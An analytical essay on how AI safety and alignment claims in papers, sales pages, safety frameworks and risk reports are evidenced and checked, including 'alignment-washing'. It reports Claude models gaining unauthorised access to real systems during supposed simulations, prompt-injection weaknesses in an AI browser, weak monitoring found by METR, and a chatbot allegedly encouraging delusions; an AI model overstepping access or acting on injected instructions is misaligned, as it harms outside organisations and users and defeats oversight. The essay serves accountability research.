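Why a detail is missing makes little difference to whether readers can check a claim. A surgeon can't examine a red-team exercise that never took place or one that stayed in a company's files. The reviews are therefore fairly good evidence of how checkable these papers are, but much weaker evidence of how safe the chatbots are. Ko and colleagues partly allowed for scattered information by also looking at published protocols and trial registrations.

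Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* compared chatbots' scores of trials against CONSORT-AI with those of earlier human reviewers. A recheck of 41 trials where the two differed found that the human reviewers had misjudged some of the content, though not enough to change the overall conclusion. A difference of a few percentage points between two reviews therefore means little.

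All of these reviews cover health care, where journals, ethics committees and trial registries already push authors to document their work. Papers on tutoring, contract reading, fraud detection or coding assistants may report less because they lack those pressures, or more because computing researchers often share code. Bastani and colleagues, who tested the maths tutors in Turkey, printed an example of each tutor's prompt in full, which most of the medical trials did not. One well-documented paper doesn't show how a whole field reports, and rates from medical trials can't be assumed to hold in law or finance.

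The systems in these reviews are old by the standards of the field. Matsuoka and colleagues published their review in August 2026 but searched for studies in January 2025. Three of the chatbots in Cho and colleagues' review ran on GPT-2, a 2019 model. Chatbots built today may not have the failures the reviewers describe, but they may have new ones.

Reporting habits may well change more slowly than the models. Ko and colleagues found no item on which adherence differed by publication year between 2023 and early 2026. Only ten of the 74 reports came from 2023 and 2024, so this is weak evidence that reporting did not improve, but it does not support the idea that the gaps were limited to the early ChatGPT papers.

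### How alignment researchers compare

It would be unfair to criticise surgeons for omitting details that alignment specialists also omit. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) ran a small pilot study of how alignment researchers report their own work. He coded ten papers: four on RLHF, three on red teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpreting a model's internal workings, and one on robustness.

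| What the paper had to contain | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Disclosure that met the transparency marker | 1 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| A citation to independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

Navaie coded only ten papers, and he did so alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. He also had a stake in the result, since he uses the gaps to argue for a code of research practice he designed. He acknowledges the small sample and the single coder, calls the figures indicative, and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

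Navaie gives most weight to the finding that none of the ten papers cited independent verification for its central claim. He counted replications, outside audits and external red-team studies as independent verification. Because the 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 27.8%, he concludes that citing such verification cannot be common. That is a little too strong, since a practice found in more than a quarter of papers would be fairly common, and the interval assumes that the ten papers are a fair sample.

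The marker also has a problem, because a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. The researchers could have asked an outside team to test their claims before publication, and apparently none did. Others may have checked some of the ten papers later, but the original papers would not show this. Measuring how often alignment claims are independently checked would require looking at the papers that cite them.

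Four papers included worst-case or adversarial results. They were the three on red teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness, all of which have such testing as their subject. None of the four RLHF papers included any. If the larger study finds the same, an applied author who follows the RLHF literature closely could describe the training properly but have no example of how to report the assistant's behavior when someone tries to make it fail.

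The evidence doesn't support a proper ranking of specialists and applied authors. Nobody has applied the measures from the audit of annotation in language-processing papers to the medical papers, or scored alignment papers against the rules that Ko and colleagues used. In a fair comparison, the same coders would answer the same questions about a mixed set of applied and alignment papers.

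## Safety claims made for products

A hospital manager who is thinking of buying the surgery assistant may never read a paper about it. She is more likely to read a sales page, perhaps with a line like this one, which is also invented:

> "Clinically aligned, rigorously red-teamed and protected by enterprise-grade guardrails."

She has no methods section to consult, and no reviewer has asked the company to define "rigorously." The patients who will rely on the assistant probably won't see the page.

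Readers ought to be able to trust a product page more than a paper in one respect, because sellers have legal duties that researchers don't. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product before making the claim. If the company advertises that tests prove something, it must have those tests. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, so a claim about drug doses needs more support than one about film recommendations.

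The company doesn't have to publish its files. A regulator can demand them, and a big hospital can ask for them before it signs a contract. Everyone else can only test the product from outside, if the terms of use allow it.

It can also be hard to tell whose safety claim it is. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as filling in web forms or updating records with little supervision. Some are kits that let a business build its own agents, so the finished agent is partly the seller's work and partly the customer's, and neither can fully see or control what the other contributed. If the hospital's staff write their own instructions for the surgery assistant, the seller's red team can't have tested them.

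### Four companies' claims

As with a paper, a buyer can ask whether a company has named a safeguard, described it, or given evidence that it works. Staufer and colleagues looked closely at three products, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2025.

HubSpot sells Breeze, a kit for building agents that work with a company's internal databases. It discloses that Breeze uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, and that the firm PacketLabs did penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no method or results, so HubSpot has only named these safeguards. Even good results might show only that a stranger can't get into the customer database, and an agent could still email the wrong customer. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, which helps prevent such mistakes, but agents that start automatically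 can run without approval.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. The main worry with such browsers is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Perplexity has published research describing a defence against this, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself. Security researchers reported several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025, and without results a customer can't tell whether the published defence would stop attacks that exploit them.

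OpenAI did better with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse and act on websites, by publishing a system card (a document about a system's abilities, risks and tests) for the agent itself. The card includes evaluations of how the agent handles forbidden requests, false statements and cyberattacks, among other things, so it provides evidence about the product people use. Most makers of chat-based agents rely on documents about the underlying model.

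The best-specified of the four claims is about a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and announced them in July. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

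It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious or worse.

An outsider with access to the transcripts could disprove that claim by finding a fifth incident. Even without them, a reader can see where the search might have failed. The first stage would have missed an incident that left no web address or similar trace, and the second stage used a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

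The wider search caught all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search, and all of them happened in exercises built by one partner, so other incidents might look different.

### Promises in safety frameworks

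The companies that build the most advanced models also make promises about future ones. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of them agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by then. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management.

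One assessment scored each company's safety framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing policy on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Airlines and reactor operators have had decades to work out their procedures, and the researchers call their own criteria aspirational. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative because it compares companies with what their competitors have already put in writing.

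Much of the lost credit was due to wording. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", even for something as serious as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues marked such commitments down because nobody can show that a company has broken them.

The frameworks scored especially low on red teaming. One criterion was whether a company commits to open-ended red teaming, meaning a search for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. No framework scored above 10%, the mark for a practice that a company barely acknowledges and gives almost no detail about carrying out. Amazon, for example, indicates that red teaming may reveal new risks, but doesn't commit to any method or level of expertise. It could keep its word with a brief test by non-experts or with no test at all.

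The companies may still do such work. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what is in the frameworks. They point out that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but they couldn't tell whether the company still does it. Their reasoning is sound, because reporting past red teaming doesn't commit a company to doing more. But a careful company that writes little down could get a low score.

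The choice to read only frameworks also affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42, which ranked third, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the team scored.

A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Outsiders noticed because the promise was clear enough to compare with what xAI did. If xAI had written only that it "may share results as appropriate", it could have released Grok 4 the same way without breaking its promise.

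### What two indexes count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of the large models that other companies build on, based on how much they disclose across 100 kinds of information. Several of these would help a reader assess the claims in this field: whether the developer publishes the instructions it gives to people who produce training data, whether it has measured the effect of its safety training, and whether it releases the code and prompts that would let someone else repeat the measurement.

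The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On safety, Wan and colleagues found that developers usually publish some evaluation of their models' risks but seldom explain it well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten many of the 100 items and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Most companies included in both years also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, though they too were scored on the revised items. Individual cases give clearer signs of growing secrecy. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training took, but it did not do so in 2025.

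A high score doesn't show that a product is safe either. IBM scored 95 for publishing nearly everything on the list, and a developer could do that while reporting alarming results.

The agent index covers systems closer to what customers buy. Staufer and colleagues tried to record 45 facts about each of 30 agents, for a total of 1,350 entries. Eight of the 45 are about safety, evaluation and social impact.

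| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Any public information, across the 240 safety entries | Missing for 135 (56%) |
| Any public information, across the other 1,110 entries | Missing for 92 (8%) |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | None disclosed for 25 of 30 agents |
| Testing by a third party | Documented for 3 of 30 |
| Guardrails | None documented for 9 of 30 |

These companies publish prices, features and the names of the models they use, but much less about safety. Business tools had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The researchers could fill in all eight safety entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

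An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments in only four of 30 cases. The paper is also inconsistent about how many agents have their own system cards, giving the number as four in one place and two in another.

Neither index would help the hospital manager much. Wan and colleagues cover the base model's supplier. Staufer and colleagues left out agents made for a single field, such as legal analysis, so they would have excluded the surgery assistant.

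### METR's look inside Anthropic

People who rely on public documents can't tell a company that has no evidence for its safety claims from one that keeps its evidence private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen some of Anthropic's private evidence.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic risk from its models is low. It presents the part on misalignment, here meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, as eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, so critics can say exactly which step they doubt.

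In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

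A customer who reads "risk is low" on a company's website will probably assume that alignment is the reason. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the claim could stop being true with the next, more capable model, even if the company's safety work stays just as good.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders could tell from the public evidence.

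The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR got much deeper access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support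 its claim of very low risk.

Deeper access also left METR with more evidence that it couldn't publish. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and it lists which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

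Preparing for an outside review sometimes helps a company find problems. While assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

Access to a company's files does little to help an auditor test a claim that is too vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is ahead of the science, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's report is a partial exception because it is structured, but one step in its argument is that its training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a certain kind of hidden misalignment. Even with access to all of Anthropic's files, METR could disagree with that claim and still be unable to show that it was false.

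### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, the Dallas company in the best-known case about the accuracy of medical AI, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit.

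The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. The state alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about products in use at several Texas hospitals. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that Texas found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled, so Texas never had to prove this.

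Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate, that the agreement concerned only that rate, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reports that the settlement was not monetary.

The company agreed to explain clearly what its figures mean whenever it advertises them or, as Kelley Drye notes, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The meaning of the figure makes a big difference. The company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, at most about 54 summaries contained a severe hallucination. If it is per statement, and a summary contains 20 statements, the limit rises to about 1,080.

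Such a claim also needs a lot of evidence. By the rule used earlier for clean red-team records, a company that wants 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000 must check about 300,000 independent cases and find no severe errors. If a doctor spent five minutes on each case, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces may have had some other good basis for its figure, but a hospital that did this calculation would have known to ask what it was.

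### The FTC's cases

The FTC has brought several cases over claims about AI. The three below ended in settlements, so the FTC's account of the facts remains an allegation.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and that the model behind it was suited only to academic writing. If the FTC is right, Workado made a mistake similar to that of a seller who tests a crisis detector in a psychiatric clinic and advertises the result to schools.

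IntelliVision claimed that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company lacked the evidence to support this. It also disputed IntelliVision's claim to have trained the software on millions of faces, putting the number of different people at about 100,000. An applied author who writes "trained on expert feedback" is making a similar claim, and the underlying records would show whether it is true.

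DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer." The phrase contains no number, but the FTC took it to mean that the service could do a human lawyer's work, and alleged that the company had never tested this. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

### California's SB 53

Advertising law covers every kind of seller, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at companies that train the most powerful models. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The largest developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

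Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The vague wording they criticised now has a legal advantage, because a company that has promised to "consider" outside testing is much safer from a fine than one that has promised to commission it. Developers must publish a framework, so they can't avoid the risk of a fine by promising nothing.

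The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a company exaggerates how safely its assistant advises one patient at a time, ordinary consumer law would apply instead.

### The states against OpenAI

Several US states are now using ordinary consumer protection law to challenge a general claim of safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

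OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The reply doesn't describe these protections. OpenAI may well have evidence for the claim, but a parent couldn't check "industry-leading" without knowing which companies OpenAI was comparing itself with, and on what measures.

### Is vague wording harder to challenge?

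Of these cases, the ones against Pieces and Workado turned most directly on a measurable claim.

| Case | Claim in dispute | What a regulator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces (Texas) | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | The rate, once Pieces defines "severe" and the unit |
| Workado (FTC) | 98% accurate | Accuracy on the kinds of text customers have |
| IntelliVision (FTC) | No racial or gender bias | Error rates for different groups |
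| DoNotPay (FTC) | "Robot lawyer" | Nothing, until someone decides what the phrase promises |
| OpenAI (nine states) | ChatGPT is safe, especially for children | Nothing, until someone decides what "safe" means |

Vague wording can still be challenged, but doing so is harder. The FTC could compare two percentages in its case against Workado, but in the DoNotPay case it first had to argue what an ordinary customer would take "robot lawyer" to mean. It then alleged that nobody had tested whether the product matched that meaning. The states suing OpenAI must also first argue what a word means to ordinary customers, and their word is even broader.

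Some wording may be too vague for that. The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "Enterprise-grade guardrails" is probably close to puffery. "Red-teamed" is a factual claim, but very little testing is enough to make it literally true. A regulator would therefore have to show that "rigorously red-teamed" led buyers to expect more testing than that. None of the cases above tested that argument.

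By publishing a number, Pieces gave Texas something to dispute, whereas a rival that advertised only "clinically safe summaries" might have attracted no attention. If regulators pursue only measurable claims, even honest companies will make fewer of them. The Texas settlement reduces this risk by letting Pieces keep advertising its rate as long as it explains the rate or has an auditor support it. A regulator could similarly require a company that advertises red teaming to state who tried to break the product, how often they succeeded and which version they tested.

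Without waiting for that, the hospital manager can ask the seller to put those details in the contract, along with an error rate and its unit. If the seller refuses, she has some reason to doubt the word "rigorously" before any patient uses the assistant.

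## When vague claims amount to alignment-washing

If the seller won't explain what it means by "rigorously red-teamed", the hospital manager may be tempted to accuse it of alignment-washing, which means using alignment terms to make people more confident in a system's safety than the evidence justifies. This accusation is more serious than a complaint about vagueness because it blames the seller for misleading people.

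### Greenwashing and its relatives

"Alignment-washing" is a variation on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it, though the author warns that the book behind this claim may be biased. The preserve exists and may help the butterflies, so washing can consist entirely of true statements.

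| Term | What someone exaggerates | How the surgery assistant's seller could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwashing | Benefit to the environment | Advertise its recycled brochures and ignore the electricity its servers use |
| Ethics washing | The influence of ethical principles on its decisions | Appoint an ethics board and never consult it |
| AI washing | The product's use of AI | Sell "AI-written" replies that nurses type by hand |
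| Safetywashing | Commitment to safety, or progress on it | Publicise a safety team that has no power to delay a release |
| Alignment-washing | How much confidence its alignment work justifies | Advertise "clinically aligned" on the strength of the supplier's general training |

Alignment-washing, safetywashing and AI washing overlap. Alignment-washing is arguably a kind of safetywashing, while AI washing needn't involve safety at all.

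In the older of its two main senses, safetywashing is when a company misleads people about how safe its products are or how much it cares about safety. *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 forum post, defines it this way and suggests that a company might feature its safety team in the media without giving the team much power. The term may not have originated on the forums, since one commenter on a 2022 forum post remembers hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

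### When a cleverer model looks safer

The other sense, presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). *Safetywashing* examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the tests weighted to best capture the differences between models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

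| Benchmark | What earns a model a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round its refusals | −31% |
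| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the ability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a developer could raise its scores just by building a bigger model.

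The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results matter most here because they measure what RLHF usually aims for, which is answers that people prefer. If the surgery team switches to a newer base model and reports a better "alignment score", the assistant may only have become more capable. Better resistance to jailbreaks would be more persuasive evidence of safety work, since on these figures it doesn't automatically improve with capability.

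Still, a safety gain that comes from capability can be real. An assistant that knows more medicine will probably recognise a swollen calf more often, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, though they may do more harm if someone misuses them. It would be alignment-washing to tell the hospital that alignment work produced the improvement. The exact correlations may be out of date, as the models were from 2024 or earlier.

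*Safety Washing*, a 2026 proposal, broadens the term further to cover any systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current tests, even when nobody has misled anyone. It describes five mechanisms behind this overestimation and proposes a rubric for auditing it, the Safety Washing Index, with four formal design requirements. It argues that published results are already evidence of all five mechanisms, but nobody seems to have published an audit that uses the index. Until someone does, there is no way to know whether two auditors would give the same system similar scores.

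### The charge in four premises

An accusation of alignment-washing over a vague claim depends on four premises:

1. **Detail:** the claim lacks the detail that an outsider would need to check it.
2. **Confidence:** it raises readers' confidence in the system's safety.
3. **Evidence:** the evidence does not justify that confidence.
4. **Responsibility:** the claimant gains from the confidence, and knew or should have known that the evidence did not justify it.

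A company that invents a precise error rate also wins confidence it doesn't deserve, but its claim is checkable and false, so we should call it fabrication rather than alignment-washing.

In a charge of alignment-washing, the easiest premise to establish is usually that details are missing. Reviews of applied studies and products often find such gaps, and a reader can check whether a page gives the number of attacks and the version tested. Details missing from the page may still be in the appendix or the supplier's documents, so both need checking before concluding that nobody has published them.

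### Do safety words raise confidence?

No experiment seems to have tested whether claims such as "aligned with RLHF", "red-teamed" or "has guardrails" make people trust a system more. The closest evidence comes from studies of certification labels, and their results conflict.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found in three experiments that labelling an AI system as trustworthy had clear effects. Participants imagined, for example, applying for a job at a company that used AI to evaluate applications, and some were told that the system had a "trustworthy AI" label from a specialist foundation. In the largest experiment, with 846 people, mostly in the UK, the label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The effect was about the same when the system only recommended music.

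Another of their experiments, with 232 people, is closer to the sample sentence. A label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than a plain label. The list described what the label stood for but included no test results for the system. If that carries over to sales pages, a company can gain trust just by naming more safeguards.

The comparison used in the largest experiment may partly explain the size of the effect. The researchers told people outright that the unlabelled systems had "not received a certification label". This made the comparison clear, but it may also have lowered trust in those systems, and few sales pages would include such a statement.

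*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect in an experiment that asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser and received no information about quality checks. A second had the same AI with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third had it with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

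| AI adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average sum invested | Felt understanding of the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and in money were small enough to be due to chance. The only clear effect was that people felt they understood the verified system better than the one with no quality information, though probably few of them could have followed the proof.

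The wording of the labels may explain why these results differ from those of de Almeida and colleagues. Tausch and colleagues told people what each check did not cover, including that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and a seller would seldom add such caveats. The null result may therefore apply only to labels that state their limits, and labels without such caveats may still raise trust.

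Who issues a label can also matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Only the seller vouches for "has guardrails" on a sales page. In a paper, the same words may gain some authority from the journal, so a surgeon might believe them there but ignore them in an advertisement.

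*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions another explanation for the mixed results, the "tipping point" idea that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy and less when it seems very good or very bad.

Technical terms can also put people off, so "RLHF" might reassure one patient and alarm another. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites earlier work in which people judged a decision-making system's fairness and trustworthiness differently depending on whether researchers called it an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "artificial intelligence". According to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), products became less popular when their descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence, even when the descriptions were otherwise identical.

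Readers who know least about the technology are probably the easiest to reassure. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on health information with 500 people. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, participants with less understanding of language models trusted them more. A fuller explanation of the risks lowered trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations), and more among people who knew less about AI. But it didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the model.

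Trust ratings also measure something different from reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered their trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed them. A reassuring phrase may likewise affect patients' stated opinion of an assistant more than their use of its advice.

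The premise about confidence is plausible for lay readers who see the claim somewhere they trust, but it probably doesn't hold for specialists, who know how little "has guardrails" commits anyone to.

### How much confidence is justified?

A vague claim can still be some evidence of safety. How much depends on how often careless sellers would make the same claim. Suppose the hospital manager believes that half of all sellers test their products seriously. Of those, 90% advertise that their product was "red-teamed". But 80% of the others do too, because so little testing counts. Among sellers who make the claim, the share who tested seriously is

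> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

So the phrase should raise her estimate from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the serious sellers publish attack counts that an auditor could check, and only 10% of the others would risk doing so. The same calculation then puts her estimate at 90%. The percentages are invented, but a claim is stronger evidence when it is hard to make without doing the work.

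A buyer who reads "red-teamed" and becomes 90% sure that the seller tested seriously is more confident than the phrase justifies. Her belief may still be correct, because the seller may have excellent evidence that it hasn't shared. She can fairly say that the seller has given no adequate evidence, but not that it has none.

### Innocent explanations

The premise about responsibility is the hardest to establish. The premise about gain means little by itself, because almost everyone gains something from sounding safe. Ren and colleagues describe companies that want good publicity and researchers who want grants. They add that people often count work as safety research just because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Responsibility depends on whether the claimant knew, or should have known, that they were promising too much.

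*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) addresses a similar question about papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It identifies 18,574 such papers and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Only 18.4% of the full texts examined gave the date of testing. The paper explicitly declines to infer bad faith. It criticizes reporting norms and incentives, and suggests that publishing delays or limited access to models may explain some of the findings.

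Their figures also help test the excuse that authors run out of space. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, and it can greatly affect results. Among papers on such models, only 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. Lack of space may explain omissions from an abstract, but not why nearly four in five full texts left out a detail that takes two or three words. These omissions concern capability tests, but the same argument applies to safety claims. A paper may not have room for a nurse's full instructions, but almost any paper has room to say that the supplier did the RLHF.

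Applied authors also depend on suppliers who disclose little. A hospital team can't report how OpenAI chose its raters if OpenAI hasn't told anyone, and it may not know that the model changed halfway through a study. This excuses the team for leaving those facts out, but not for hiding the gap with a confident claim. The team could write that the supplier reports using RLHF but has not published the details.

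Trade secrets may excuse a missing system prompt or classifier design, but they hardly excuse missing error rates, which a competitor can't copy.

Authors also copy one another. A doctoral student who needs a sentence about safety may take "aligned with RLHF" from an earlier paper that copied it from the supplier's website. The phrase can spread through a field this way without anyone intending to mislead, but authors are still responsible for what they publish.

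People writing outside their own field have the best excuse for vague claims. A surgeon may honestly think that "RLHF" is a complete description, like the name of a standard operation. If no reviewer or colleague has told her otherwise, it seems harsh to say she should have known. She loses that excuse if a reviewer asks who the raters were and she leaves the sentence unchanged. Companies that build and sell language-model products don't have this excuse to begin with.

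### Three invented cases

In a clinical paper, three surgeons test an assistant on 200 questions from patients and describe it as "aligned with RLHF". They took the description from the supplier's website and did no training themselves. Because the phrase is so vague, colleagues who see it in a respected journal may well believe that clinicians shaped the assistant's answers. The supplier's general training doesn't justify that belief, though the surgeons' own test may justify some confidence in the assistant. The surgeons benefit a little because the phrase makes their paper sound more thorough, but they had no idea that it could mislead. This is bad reporting that a correction would fix.

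The start-up behind the sales page advertises the assistant as "rigorously red-teamed". Its emails show that two founders spent an afternoon typing in a dozen questions. An employee warned them that "rigorously" was an exaggeration, but they kept the word because hospitals had been asking about safety. This is alignment-washing if the page persuades any buyers, and only an attempt at it otherwise. Without the emails, the manager would know that the claim was vague and that the company stood to gain, but not how little testing the founders had done.

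A laboratory reports that twelve outside experts made 2,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon from its new model, three of which succeeded. It withholds the prompts for security reasons but lets an independent auditor read them. The charge of alignment-washing fails here because the auditor can check the result.

| Premise | Surgeons' paper | Start-up's sales page | Laboratory's report |
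|---|---|---|---|
| Detail is missing | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The claim raises confidence | Probably holds | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| Evidence does not justify the confidence | Holds for "aligned" | Holds | Unclear to the public; the auditor can judge |
| Claimant gains, and knew or should have known | Gains a little, but probably did not know | Holds | Gains; the rest depends on the evidence |

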